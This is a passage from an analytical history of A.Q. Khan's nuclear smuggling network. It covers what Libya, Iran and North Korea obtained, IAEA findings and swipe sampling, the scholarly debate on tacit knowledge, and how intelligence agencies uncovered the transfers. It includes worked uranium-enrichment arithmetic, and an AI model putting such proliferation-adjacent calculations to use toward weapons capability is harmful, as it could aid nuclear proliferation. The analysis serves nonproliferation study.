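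Breivik and Toft reviewed the competing accounts in 2007 and thought it implausible that Khan had worked without at least the tacit acceptance of powerful people, since the military guarded his laboratory and large quantities of hardware left Pakistan. That seems right for the hardware, but how much the government knew or approved probably differed by customer. Albright and Hinderstein consider North Korea the sale that the government is most likely to have known about or approved. Khan travelled there with military staff, and Pakistan wanted North Korean missile technology. Khan said that an army chief, General Jehangir Karamat, knew of the exchange, but Karamat denies this. For Iran, the evidence of official knowledge includes Beg's reported conversations. The Libyan order depended least on Pakistan. Most of the parts came from workshops abroad and reached Libya without passing through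 Pakistan, after Musharraf had removed Khan from his laboratory in March 2001.

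## What Libya, Iran and North Korea received and what they built with it

The IAEA knows most about Libya, which opened its programme to inspectors after renouncing it in December 2003. Iran gave inspectors access and documents in stages, often after a long wait. North Korea never gave them access to its enrichment work. The figures for Libya are therefore much more reliable than those for North Korea, and those for Iran are in between.

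In its closing report on Libya, the IAEA calls a state's account "consistent" if it agrees with everything the agency has found, and "not inconsistent" if there is too little information to confirm it and nothing credible to contradict it. The weaker phrase appears often because much of the work it was investigating was secret and left few records.

### Libya

Libya tried to develop a centrifuge before it bought any. A European expert began helping Libyan technicians with a design in the early 1980s, and when he left in 1992 they still had no working machine. Under a 1991 deal with Khan's network, Libya received drawings and some components, but Libyan officials thought they had overpaid. A UN embargo in 1992 delayed the rest, and much of the equipment Libya had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai.

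Substantial deliveries to Libya began in 1997, with 20 assembled P-1 centrifuges and components for another 200. (The IAEA's reports on Libya call the P-1 and P-2 the L-1 and L-2.) According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2004), the components did not include aluminium rotors or magnets, so they were not enough to build working centrifuges. Investigators later learned that another supplier had shipped some P-1 rotor tubes, but Libya seems to have had not many more than 20 centrifuges that it could run.

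Libya took about three years to get one of the centrifuges working. It said the first successful test had taken place by October 2000, and it then began to install cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines. None of the cascades was complete in April 2002, when Libya decided to move the equipment for security reasons. It carried out two more successful high-speed tests later that year. Libya said it had never put uranium into any of the machines.

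The P-2 programme got less far. Libya received two sample machines, and parts for the 10,000 it ordered began to arrive in quantity in December 2002. A year later it had a large stock of components but no rotating parts, so it could not have assembled a single P-2 from them. Inspectors who examined the shipments in January 2004 found them still in unopened boxes. One last container arrived in March, after Libya had given up the programme, and Libya reported it. The order for 10,000 machines is well established, since the IAEA checked it against payment records, shipping documents and interviews with members of the network.

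The network also supplied instructions. Libya handed over one compact disc with a full set of P-1 drawings and manuals for assembly and testing, and another with similar material for the P-2. Its engineers took courses abroad in welding, heat treatment, gas handling, quality control and computerised machining. According to Libya, they received no practical training in assembling or operating a centrifuge.

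Libya received the weapon documents in late 2001 or early 2002 and said it had not assessed whether they were credible. The IAEA found this surprising because Libya was spending so heavily on enrichment. Inspectors who toured missile plants, universities and institutes for casting and welding found no signs of weapon work, and concluded that Libya could not have made the components of a bomb. Libya also said it had received no other weapon documents and nothing on weapons in electronic form, a claim the agency considered practically impossible to prove or disprove.

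Inspectors found particles of enriched uranium in Libya. Libya said they came from equipment previously used elsewhere, and at least one of its P-1 casings had been in service in the supplier country until 1987. In 2005 Pakistan sent centrifuge components to the IAEA for sampling, and the results supported Libya's explanation. The finding that Libya enriched no uranium is therefore one of the better-supported ones.

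### What Libya's uranium could have produced

A centrifuge plant also needs UF6, and Libya had very little. It received two small cylinders holding about 25 kg each in September 2000 and a large one holding about 1,600 kg in February 2001. The IAEA later rounded the total to two tonnes. One small cylinder contained depleted uranium, the waste from enrichment, at 0.3% uranium-235. The IAEA reported in August 2004 that laboratory analysis showed the large cylinder contained natural uranium.

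How much bomb material this could have yielded follows from two equations. The first keeps track of the uranium-235. If F is the mass of uranium fed in, P the product and W the waste, and x is the fraction of uranium-235 in each, then

F / P = (x_P − x_W) / (x_F − x_W)

For a product at 90%, waste at 0.3% and natural uranium at 0.711%, the plant must take in 218 kg of uranium for every kilogram of product, and the other 217 kg leave as waste.

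The second equation gives the separative work:

work = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The function V, which the physicist Paul Dirac derived, assigns a value to uranium according to how far its isotopes have been separated. It is zero for an even mixture and rises towards either pure isotope. V is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the natural feed. One kilogram of product therefore takes

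1.758 + 217.25 × 5.771 − 218.25 × 4.869 ≈ 193 units.

If Libya had assembled 5,900 of the P-2 centrifuges it ordered, and each had supplied 3.3 separative work units (SWU) a year, the plant would have supplied about 19,500 SWU a year. That is enough to produce roughly 100 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, or between three and four significant quantities by the IAEA's measure. The 3.3 figure is cautious, since 38 North's *North Korea's Nuclear Enrichment* notes that analysts often credit the P-2 with five.

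The uranium in the cylinder would have supplied this plant for 18 days. The 1,600 kg of UF6 contained about 1,080 kg of uranium, which would have yielded 5 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. Even a plant that extracted all the uranium-235 would have obtained less than 8 kg, against a significant quantity of 25 kg. The UF6 that Libya received was therefore enough to test machines and train operators, but not to make a bomb.

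Libya had originally agreed to buy 20 tonnes of UF6. If that had also been natural uranium, it would have produced about 62 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, or two significant quantities, and supplied the plant for a little over seven months. After that, Libya would have had to make its own UF6.

Libya had plenty of uranium but no way to turn yellowcake into UF6. Between 1978 and 1981 it imported yellowcake from Niger containing 1,587 tonnes of uranium, enough to supply a plant of 5,900 centrifuges for more than 70 years. It had reported the roughly 1,000 tonnes that arrived after its safeguards agreement took effect. In 1982 it openly asked the IAEA for help with producing uranium fluorides. The agency declined but later provided a small training project in fluoride chemistry. Libya then bought a modular conversion plant from a Japanese company but never received the part that would have made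 UF6. In 1995 its nuclear scientists asked the government to buy equipment for 15 to 30 tonnes a year, but according to Libya it acquired none. Ten thousand centrifuges would have been of little use without a conversion plant or a regular supplier of UF6.

### Iran

Iran started by searching the technical literature in 1985, then turned to the black market in 1987 with its prime minister's written approval. Iran's evidence for the first deal includes a single handwritten page recording the offer. According to Annan's *Letter dated 6 February 2006 from the Secretary-General* (2006), which passed the IAEA's papers on Iran to the UN Security Council, the offer included a disassembled centrifuge, drawings and calculations for a complete plant, materials for 2,000 centrifuges, workshop equipment, and the means to turn enriched uranium back into metal and cast it.

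Iran said that it took only a small part of this: drawings, specifications and some components of one or two disassembled P-1 machines. The drawings included layouts for six cascades of 168 machines each and for a plant of 2,000 machines. The papers also contained a 15-page description of how to reduce UF6 to metal and cast the metal into hemispheres, a shape used in weapons, although it gave no dimensions. Iran said that the network had added this document without being asked. The IAEA judged Iran's version of the centrifuge purchase "consistent" with other evidence, including interviews with members of the network, in its fullest account of the programme, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council Resolutions* (2007).

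Little happened on the project between 1987 and 1993. Iran said that it had assigned only three researchers to it in those years and had not asked the network for help with technical problems. The evidence for both points is mainly Iran's own statements, which the agency found "not inconsistent" with what it knew.

The second round of deliveries was larger and is less well documented. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004) lists components for 500 P-1 machines, in two shipments that reportedly arrived in March 1994 and July 1996, along with a duplicate set of drawings. At the start of 2006 Iran had still produced no records of the meetings that led to the sale. Iran and members of the network also disagreed about who had approached whom. By 2007 the agency had concluded that most of the goods were originally meant for Libya, which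 explains what happened to some of the equipment stranded in Dubai.

Some of the parts were poor, and in 1997 the network had to replace defective bellows, the thin flexible joints between sections of a long rotor that help it pass safely through speeds at which it would otherwise shake itself apart. To make up for the bad components, the network gave Iran a full set of general P-2 drawings at a meeting in Dubai. Iran first dated the drawings to 1994, then to about 1995, and later said the meeting took place in 1996. Key members of the network confirmed the handover. The IAEA found no credible evidence that Iran had also received P-2 machines or parts at that time.

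Officials from Iran's atomic energy organisation held 13 meetings with the network between 1994 and 1999, and their technical questions show that they could not produce reliable centrifuges or make all the components. Iran put more people on the work after 1997, brought in a university around 1998, and successfully tested P-1 machines at the end of the decade. It first fed UF6 into a centrifuge in 1999. By 2002 it had run uranium through as many as 19 machines at a workshop in Tehran.

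By this stage Iran was making components in its own workshops, most of which belonged to military industrial organisations, but it still bought special steel, high-strength aluminium and vacuum equipment abroad. In 2001 it began building two enrichment plants at Natanz, a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges and a main plant for more than 50,000, although Khan's network had supplied parts for only 500.

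Inspectors counted the centrifuges at Natanz, so those numbers are reliable. On 3 November 2007 the main plant had 18 cascades of 164 centrifuges each, or 2,952 centrifuges, and operators had fed UF6 into all the cascades. But the plant was working badly. Since February it had taken in only 1,240 kg of UF6, less than the IAEA expected of a facility of its design. If the product was 4.8% uranium-235, as Iran said, and the waste 0.3%, the plant had done about 500 units of separative work so far that year, a tenth of what a significant quantity requires. The highest enrichment in the agency's own samples was 4.0%. Iran later improved its machines and their operation considerably, and from 2021 it enriched uranium to 60%.

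Iran could also make its own UF6, the gas fed into centrifuges, and the inability to do so would have stopped Libya. Iran had planned to buy a uranium conversion plant from China, and when the contract fell through in 1997, it kept the designs and built the plant itself, without relying on Khan. By November 2007 the plant had produced UF6 containing 266 tonnes of uranium, all of it under IAEA surveillance.

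Iran used the P-2 drawings to develop a centrifuge that Khan had not sold. According to Iran, nobody worked on the drawings until 2002, when a private contractor in Tehran took on the job. He decided that Iran could not make maraging-steel rotors with bellows, so he designed a shorter carbon-fibre rotor that needed no bellows, and by June 2003 he had made seven. In 2004 the IAEA doubted that the drawings had gone unused for seven years, partly because the contractor had redesigned the machine so quickly, but it later accepted Iran's account of his work. Iran developed his design into the IR-2 centrifuge. ISIS (2008), an American research institute that studies nuclear programmes, explained that the shorter machine costs less to produce than a P-2 and matches its output because carbon-fibre rotors can spin much faster than steel ones.

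### North Korea

No inspector has checked what North Korea received, and the best evidence comes from the seller's side. President Musharraf wrote in his memoirs that North Korea had obtained P-1 and P-2 centrifuges, special oils and other equipment from Pakistan, and that its engineers had trained at Khan's laboratory. As president, he had access to Pakistan's own investigation, but he also had an interest in blaming Khan.

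Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, estimates in *North Korea's Long Path to Uranium Enrichment Capacity* (2020) that North Korea received about two dozen centrifuges and small amounts of UF6. He places the transfer after 1997 but notes that other writers date it to 2000 or 2002. The number of centrifuges is a reasonable estimate, but the date is uncertain by about five years.

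North Korea seems to have begun work on enrichment in the late 1980s, when it bought vacuum equipment from a German company. Most of the equipment was for a fuel factory, although some of the pumps would have suited centrifuge experiments. According to Heinonen, North Korea ran into difficulties and looked for help, as Iran and Libya did. After the deliveries from Pakistan, it began buying on a much larger scale, including large quantities of high-strength aluminium from Russia and Britain in 2002 and 2003. 38 North infers plans for about 5,000 centrifuges from such purchases, while Heinonen reports an estimate of 8,000 to 12,000 by David Albright, an American specialist in illicit nuclear trade. The gap between these figures shows how uncertain it is to estimate centrifuge numbers from purchases.

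In November 2010, a group of Americans led by Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, visited North Korea's nuclear centre at Yongbyon at the country's invitation. They were the first outsiders to see the result, a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades. The centrifuges looked like the P-2. The North Koreans said that the plant was running, that it did 8,000 units of separative work a year, and that it made low-enriched fuel for a reactor under construction.

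The visitors saw the centrifuges, so it is well established that the hall existed and roughly how large it was. The output figure is only the hosts' claim. If it was true, each machine supplied four separative work units a year, and the whole plant could have made about 41 kg of 90% enriched uranium annually if North Korea had rearranged it to do so. The rotor material is also uncertain. 38 North describes the rotors as maraging steel, but Heinonen knows of no evidence that North Korea ever bought any.

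The speed of construction suggests North Korea had practised elsewhere. The hosts said they had started work on the plant in April 2009, only 19 months before the visit. By Heinonen's rule of thumb, an experienced developer needs five years: one to test single machines, one for small cascades, one for full-sized cascades and two to build up a plant of 1,000 to 2,000 machines. He therefore thinks North Korea had an earlier research site, which nobody has identified.

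North Korea may also have been a supplier. 38 North and Heinonen both state that the UF6 Libya received came from North Korea, and Heinonen says it went through Pakistan. But the IAEA report that Heinonen cites mentions only "another country". The agency compared impurities in the gas with its historical records and found no match. Since Tahir named Pakistan as the source, it seems better to leave the question open.

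### How much the transfers helped

The three programmes compare as follows:

| | Libya | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| First drawings from Khan | 1991 | 1987 | Probably late 1990s |
| Machines and parts delivered | 20 P-1s, 200 incomplete sets, two P-2s, many P-2 parts | Sample parts, then components for 500 P-1s | About two dozen P-1s and P-2s |
| First successful test of a P-1 or P-2 | By October 2000 | End of the 1990s | Unknown |
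| Largest installation seen | Unfinished cascades | 2,952 P-1s in 2007 | About 2,000 P-2 types in 2010 |

What the buyers received poorly predicts what they built. Libya and North Korea started with a similar number of complete centrifuges, and Libya had many more parts on the way. Iran took about twelve years to get from its first drawings to a working centrifuge. None of the three obtained material for a bomb from Khan's centrifuges while the network was operating. North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium from its own reactor.

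One explanation is tacit knowledge, skill that people learn from practice or from experts rather than from drawings and documents. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued for its importance in a 1995 article, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. The American weapon designers they interviewed relied on judgement that they had built up over years and could not fully write down. The article also pointed out that states with good information about earlier bombs had not built their own much faster. Soviet spies obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists still took four years after the war to test a copy. However, they needed much of that time to build a reactor and produce the plutonium, so the delay is weaker evidence for tacit knowledge than it first appears.

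In his 2005 article *Ringing in Proliferation*, Alexander Montgomery used similar reasoning to argue that Khan's customers were much less advanced than alarmed accounts of the network implied, and that buying designs and parts had not given them the skill to use them. The facts known about Libya by then supported his argument. A centrifuge has to be assembled and balanced so finely that a small error can destroy it, and Libya's engineers had manuals for this but, by their own account, no teacher. Iran had no teacher at first either. Khan's own career also supports the argument, since he brought Pakistan several years of experience around Dutch centrifuge engineers as well as drawings.

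In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues almost the opposite. He studied the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly any state could now build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials. The machine has not changed much, while ordinary machine tools and engineering skills have improved everywhere. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on the article, he counted 14 countries that had succeeded with minimal staff and technical resources. If Kemp is right, the transfers mattered less than the effort to stop them suggests.

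Kemp also draws on studies that governments once kept secret. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes one by Union Carbide, a contractor to the American nuclear authorities. Its analysts thought that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant, but that it would need help from more experienced countries to do so quickly. A country may therefore be able to build something itself and still save years by buying it.

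Kemp does see one remaining obstacle. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that a state must know how to run a research and development programme, and he named Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries held back by their own institutions. He and Montgomery therefore disagree less than it first appears. Both would expect Libya to do badly even with a warehouse full of parts, but Montgomery would blame missing skills, while Kemp would blame the state's inability to organise people to acquire them.

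Libya's program ended too early to show which of them is right. The network had not delivered the P-2 rotors when Libya gave up, so even a highly skilled team could not have built the plant. The 1997 machines are a fairer test. Libya took three years to get one of them spinning, which is slow by Heinonen's standard. But its engineers were evidently capable of some difficult work, since they assembled the Japanese conversion plant, which had arrived without instructions, and tested it without uranium.

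Iran's long delay is ambiguous evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge, since three researchers would have made slow progress with any technology. Iran succeeded within about two years of deciding to put in more people, which favours Kemp's explanation, but it had also had years of technical discussions with Khan's associates, which favours Montgomery's. The available records do not show how much each factor contributed.

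In 2003 Iran said that it had developed its centrifuges since 1997 from published information, computer simulation and tests without uranium. The IAEA's experts concluded that nobody could have reached the level they saw at Natanz that way, and Iran later admitted both to the purchases and to tests with UF6. The experts' finding does not show that Khan's help was indispensable, because a longer programme with uranium tests might have reached the same level without it.

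North Korea also fits both views. Unlike Libya's engineers, its engineers had practical instruction at a laboratory that ran centrifuges. They also came from a much stronger nuclear establishment. The Soviet Union had trained North Korean specialists since 1959, and in the 1980s the country built a reactor and a plutonium extraction plant with very little foreign equipment. Given that record, it could probably have learned to build centrifuges eventually, even without the laboratory instruction.

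All three cases count somewhat against Kemp's strongest claim, since Iran, Libya and North Korea each tried first without Khan and ended up paying him. But the sample is biased, because governments that succeeded on their own had no reason to buy from Khan. Those governments appear in Kemp's list of successes instead. The Tehran contractor's short rotor also supports Kemp's point about simple machines, because a centrifuge with that design did not need the hardest component.

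On balance, the transfers probably saved Iran and North Korea several years, though nobody can say how many. They spared both countries a search through designs that would not have worked, and gave them real parts to measure and copy. Iran lost some of the time it saved to dealing with faulty components. The IAEA called the network "of decisive importance" to Libya, which would have had almost no centrifuge programme without it. Unlike Libya, Iran could continue without the network. Iranian officials reported no meetings with Khan's people after June 1999, two years before construction began at Natanz.

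## How and when the transfers were discovered

An exile group exposed Iran's enrichment plants, British and American intelligence services detected Libya's orders, and North Korea eventually invited foreigners to see its centrifuges. IAEA inspectors did not make the first discovery in any of the three countries and did most of their work afterwards. In Iran, they uncovered a good deal that the exiles had not reported.

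### Iran

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, told a press conference in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. Iran had passed off the Natanz site as a centre for research on desertification. The IAEA began asking questions, and in February 2003 Iran acknowledged that it was building two enrichment plants at Natanz.

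Western intelligence agencies had suspected since the early 1990s that Pakistan was helping Iran with centrifuges, according to Albright and Hinderstein, but their governments did little about it. Iran's progress surprised the inspectors who first entered Natanz in February 2003. The BBC correspondent Gordon Corera described the visit in a talk, Carnegie Council's *Shopping for Bombs* (2006). Olli Heinonen, then an inspector, asked his escort how Iran had managed it, and the escort said the information came from the internet. Trevor Edwards, a British inspector, knew this was false because the machines matched the ones he remembered from working at Urenco in the 1970s, down to the tolerances of individual parts.

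Although the design had been recognised, the IAEA still could not tell in November 2003 whether the plans had come directly from Pakistan or from a middleman who had bought or stolen them there, diplomats told the Los Angeles Times (*Iran-Pakistan Atomic Link Seen*). Pakistan denied giving Iran any nuclear help.

The plants at Natanz were not proof of a violation either, because no uranium had reached them yet. In February 2003 Iran admitted that it had imported uranium in 1991 without reporting it, but insisted that it had never put any into a centrifuge. Inspectors could check this claim at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran, which had once passed for a watch factory and where Iran now said it had made centrifuge parts. Iran kept them out in February and let them look around in March, but would not let them take samples. By the time it allowed sampling in August, workers had moved the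 equipment to another site and renovated one of the buildings, but inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium.

### How a swipe reveals a machine's past

Inspectors take a swipe sample by wiping a surface with a clean cotton square and sealing it in a bag for the laboratory. The method works because centrifuge plants leak small amounts of UF6. When the gas escapes from a joint or an opened machine, it reacts with moisture in the air and forms solid particles, many about a thousandth of a millimetre across. They settle on floors, tools and casings and are very hard to remove completely. Each particle keeps the enrichment of the gas it formed from, and even one this small contains several billion uranium atoms, enough for a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by mass, to measure the proportions of the isotopes.

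Analysts measure particles one at a time because an average would hide the rare, highly enriched ones. If a cloth holds a thousand particles of natural uranium and one particle of the same size enriched to 54%, the mixture is only 0.76% uranium-235, barely above the natural level. The single particle shows that the surface has been in contact with material from a much more capable enrichment plant. It does not show where or when the contact occurred, since particles travel with the equipment.

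The IAEA took about 300 samples in Iran and found uranium that matched nothing in Iran's declared inventory. Iran said it had never enriched beyond 1.2%, yet some particles were enriched to about 70%. Many particles enriched to around 54% came from imported parts and from rotors Iran had assembled with those parts, while parts made in Iran carried mostly low-enriched uranium.

Several details favoured Iran's explanation that the highly enriched uranium had arrived on second-hand parts. The samples with highly enriched uranium contained almost no depleted uranium, although an enrichment plant produces far more depleted uranium than enriched uranium. Inspectors also found uranium particles enriched to 54% in filters at the Natanz pilot plant before it had started running. Many particles contained uranium-236, which forms in reactors and is very rare in nature, so whoever enriched the uranium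 had probably used recycled reactor fuel.

The match was imperfect. Particles enriched to about 36% were concentrated mainly in one room at Kalaye, and information from the supplier country suggested that it was not the source of all the highly enriched uranium. In November 2004 the IAEA concluded that the samples tended to support Iran's account of much of the contamination, but it did not rule out other explanations, including secret enrichment in Iran. After Pakistan sent centrifuge components for testing in 2005, the agency found that the results again supported a foreign origin for most of the highly enriched particles.

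The swipes exposed the purchases because Iran could explain the particles only by admitting it had imported parts. It had previously said it developed the programme itself. In August 2003 it acknowledged receiving drawings through a foreign intermediary around 1987, and in October it admitted testing centrifuges with UF6. Iran said the tests had used 1.9 kg of gas from the unreported 1991 import. It had earlier said this gas was missing because valves had leaked.

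Sampling also revealed a false entry in Iran's nuclear accounts. In 1998 Iran wrote off some depleted uranium as lost in processing. Inspectors later found traces of a depleted uranium compound in laboratory waste, and Iran admitted that it had used the material in secret conversion experiments.

Inspectors were fortunate that Khan's network had sold Iran used equipment. The new parts that the SCOPE factory in Malaysia made for Libya had never touched uranium, so inspectors would have learned nothing about enrichment by swiping them.

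### Libya

Intelligence services learned of the Libyan transfers years before the inspectors did. During the 1990s British intelligence picked up occasional clues that Khan was discussing nuclear sales. By early 2000 it had placed him at the centre of an international network, according to the Iraq Inquiry, a British public inquiry. In April 2000 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for the British government, reported that someone was supplying enrichment equipment to a Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya, and that evidence linked Khan to the trade. By March 2002 the committee knew about Dubai and the production in Malaysia.

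American agencies were also tracking the network. The Washington Times (2004) reported that they had put Khan under electronic surveillance in 2000. In *Case Study*, a chapter on Libya, a US presidential commission on weapons intelligence found that the agencies had known by 2000 that Khan's network was shipping centrifuge technology to Libya, and had later learned that it had also supplied a weapon design.

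The agencies were much better at tracking Libya's purchases than at judging what Libya could do with them. In 1999 American analysts estimated that Libya could have a nuclear weapon in 2015 at the earliest. In 2001 they brought the date forward to 2007, which inspections later showed to be unrealistic. The commission blamed analysts' habit of treating the purchase of parts as proof of the ability to use them.

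Libya approached Britain in March 2003 and began secret talks with British and American officials about giving up its weapons programmes. That autumn a team from the CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, visited Libya. Corera told the Carnegie Council that the team struggled to get the Libyans to admit to everything they had. The Libyans feared that the two governments would get a confession and then invade.

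While the talks continued, the agencies tracked a shipment of SCOPE's centrifuge parts to Dubai, where the German-owned ship *BBC China* took on five containers for Libya (Mishra, 2006). The United States and Britain arranged with German and Italian authorities to divert the ship to Taranto in southern Italy, where officials inspected it on 4 October 2003. They found the Malaysian parts but missed others from Turkey, which Albright and Hinderstein say went on to Libya. Libya later handed over the Turkish parts.

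Libya opened the talks seven months before the seizure and announced its decision eleven weeks after it. This timing does not support the Washington Times (2007) account, in which the seizure made Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's leader, capitulate immediately. But the seizure did give the negotiators physical proof while Libya was still deciding how much to admit. *Case Study* calls that proof a critical factor, but also suggests that Libya's slow technical progress may have made the programme easier to give up. Gaddafi also wanted American investment and an end to Libya's isolation. The seizure probably had more effect on how much Libya disclosed than on its willingness to negotiate.

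Libya announced its decision on 19 December 2003 and briefed the head of the IAEA the next day, more than three and a half years after the British committee's April 2000 assessment.

In the mid-1990s, IAEA inspectors in Iraq discovered that Khan had offered in 1990 to help Iraq make centrifuges and design a bomb. The Iraqis had suspected a trap by a Western intelligence service and asked for a sample of what he could provide. They told the inspectors that they had received nothing. The offer showed that Khan was willing to sell, but it gave inspectors no reason to look in Libya.

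Once Libya opened its programme, it became the IAEA's best source on the network. Agency officials told VOA, the American state broadcaster, that Libya's information had been crucial in identifying the suppliers. But the history Libya gave inspectors in 2003 left out its dealings with Khan before 1995, and the IAEA learned of them only in 2007, from members of the network.

### North Korea

The CIA told the US Congress in late 2001 that North Korea was trying to buy large quantities of material for centrifuges, according to Hecker (2010). In October 2002 American diplomats presented their evidence in Pyongyang and said afterwards that North Korean officials had admitted to an enrichment programme. North Korea denied making any such admission. Late that year the CIA published an estimate suggesting that North Korea could make enough enriched uranium for two bombs a year by about 2005, but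 the agency had become less confident by 2007.

Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea had frozen its plutonium production, and IAEA inspectors were at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze. The agreement collapsed after the accusation about a uranium programme, which the IAEA had never seen. In December 2002 North Korea expelled the inspectors, so the dispute over uranium ended the IAEA's monitoring of the plutonium programme.

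The next physical evidence came from material that North Korea gave the United States. Analysts found minute traces of highly enriched uranium on aluminium tubes and on copies of Yongbyon production records handed over in 2008. Hecker thought the traces might mean that North Korea had enriched uranium to that level itself. The particles found in Iran and Libya suggest another possibility, that North Korea's centrifuges from Pakistan were already contaminated when they arrived. Without access to the equipment and buildings, nobody could make the kind of comparison that inspectors made in Iran.

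North Korea publicly acknowledged an enrichment programme in June 2009, but outsiders did not know its size. In October 2010 David Albright and Paul Brannan concluded from North Korea's purchases that it could build at least a pilot plant. Hecker was more sceptical. He expected to see a "couple of dozen" centrifuges, according to Crail in *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant*, but on 12 November his hosts showed him about 2,000.

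The centrifuges were in a former fuel factory that American officials had been monitoring until North Korea expelled them in April 2009, the month it said work on the plant began. Jack Pritchard, a former American envoy, had learned of the plant on a visit a few days before Hecker's and had urged North Korean officials to show it to international inspectors, or at least to Hecker. Like Heinonen, Hecker believes North Korea had practised at another site, and he thinks it probably has a second, undisclosed plant.

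### The delays compared

| | First transfer | First known outside suspicion | Public confirmation | Years from first transfer to confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 1987 | Early 1990s | February 2003 | About 16 |
| Libya | January 1991 | 2000 | December 2003 | Nearly 13 |
| North Korea | Between 1997 and 2002 | Late 1990s | November 2010 | 8 to 13 |

The dates of first suspicion come from intelligence services or later accounts of what they knew, and secret files may contain earlier dates. The suspicions also concerned different things: Pakistani help in Iran's case, network shipments in Libya's, and a less specific nuclear connection with Khan in North Korea's. The confirmation dates mark when Iran and Libya acknowledged their programmes and when outsiders first saw North Korea's centrifuges. Iran did not admit to foreign drawings until six months after it acknowledged Natanz.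 Using North Korea's own announcement in June 2009 as the confirmation date would shorten its delay by almost a year and a half.

### Watching the network or stopping it

Britain put off action against the network until 2003 so that its agencies could map it more fully and learn about Khan's other customers. Meanwhile, between early 2000 and the seizure of the *BBC China*, Libya received its sample P-2 centrifuges, the network's UF6, the weapon documents and a large stock of P-2 parts.

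George Tenet, the CIA's director, defended the long operation in a speech in February 2004. As VOA reported, he said British and American agents had identified the network's scientists, front companies, finances and factories on three continents. If they had acted against one workshop at the start, Khan's associates could have moved the order to another and become more careful. According to Corera's Carnegie Council talk, officials considered blowing up plants in Malaysia but rejected the idea.

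Pakistan was a further reason to wait. Khan was a national hero there, and after September 2001 the United States needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda. Carnegie Endowment (2006) argues that earlier American sanctions, imposed in 1990, had backfired by spurring Khan's network to do more and by depriving the United States of contacts who might have helped to expose it. A demand for Khan's removal therefore needed very strong evidence. In September 2003, in a New York hotel room, Tenet showed President Musharraf details of Khan's activities, but Pakistan still did not arrest Khan. Early in 2004, after Libya's disclosure, the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, warned Musharraf that the United States would soon make the evidence public, and Pakistan then moved against Khan.

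This sequence shows that proof and publicity mattered, but not that the agencies needed three years to obtain them. According to Corera, British and American officials could not work out how to stop Khan until Libya decided, for its own reasons, to confess. What the agencies already knew helped them use this opportunity and made it harder for Libya to hide things, but they could not have counted on a customer confessing.

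Albright and Hinderstein argue more broadly that the United States and its allies had many hints in the 1980s and 1990s, including Pakistan's help to Iran and Khan's offer to Iraq, but repeatedly put other interests first. In the 1980s the main one was Pakistan's support for the Afghan fighters opposing the Soviet Union. European governments had opportunities too, since many of Khan's suppliers were European businessmen whom the authorities already knew. One supplier told Corera that the authorities had watched every deal he did with Khan.

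Until the late 1990s the agencies mostly watched Khan buy for Pakistan and did not follow up the signs that he was also selling, so their failure to act in that period cannot be defended as patient surveillance. This matters most for Iran, whose last known meeting with the network was in June 1999. Nothing the agencies did after 2000 could have prevented its purchases. The later decision to wait mainly affected Libya, and perhaps North Korea, where the date of the transfer is uncertain.

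Waiting to act on Libya's equipment turned out well. The network never delivered the P-2 rotors, and after December 2003 the United States removed the centrifuges, the UF6 and the weapon documents. But the agencies did not know how badly Libya was doing. They estimated that it might have a bomb by 2007, so the risk they accepted by waiting was larger than the actual one. By January 2003 the British committee was particularly worried about how far the network's help might take Libya.

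Waiting worked less well for containing information than for recovering equipment. Corera reports that from 2002, when British and American agencies were already watching the network, its members in Dubai were copying centrifuge designs onto compact discs. Governments could recover crates of parts from Libya, but they could not be sure of recovering every disc. The agencies also overheard talk of another customer, whom they apparently never identified.

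Moving from watching the network to stopping it also caused problems. Albright and Hinderstein think that news of the *BBC China* seizure came out too early and prompted some members to destroy evidence. Prosecutors also found it hard to build cases, partly because agencies were reluctant to let courts use secret intelligence.

### Why the IAEA heard so little

British officials had limited faith in the treaties and inspections by then. Tim Dowse, a Foreign Office official, told the Iraq Inquiry that by 2001 the non-proliferation regimes had seemed "important but not sufficient". The agencies have not publicly explained in full why they told the IAEA so little, but several reasons are fairly clear.

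One reason not to tell the IAEA was the risk of a leak. The IAEA answers to a board of governments and employs staff from many countries, and the agencies had informants and intercepts inside the network to protect. Corera told the Carnegie Council that the agencies also had to coordinate the Libyan talks with the operation against Khan so that neither would alert him. He described cooperation with the IAEA as difficult, partly for political reasons. The two governments also disagreed with the IAEA over Iraq in 2002 and 2003, which probably made cooperation harder.

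The IAEA's limited powers were another reason. Inspectors had no authority to search a machine shop in Malaysia or a warehouse in Dubai for centrifuge parts. They could have requested a special inspection in Libya, but would have had to consult the Libyan government first. Libya, and probably Khan, would then have known that someone had informed on them.

The UF6 is the exception, because Libya was obliged to report it and the IAEA had clear authority to ask about it. *Case Study* confirms that American agencies had intelligence about this delivery before Libya's disclosure, although the commission does not say when they obtained it. Sharing that intelligence would have given the IAEA something specific to investigate, but it would also have risked exposing the surveillance of Khan.

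## Changes to inspections and export controls, and what they still miss

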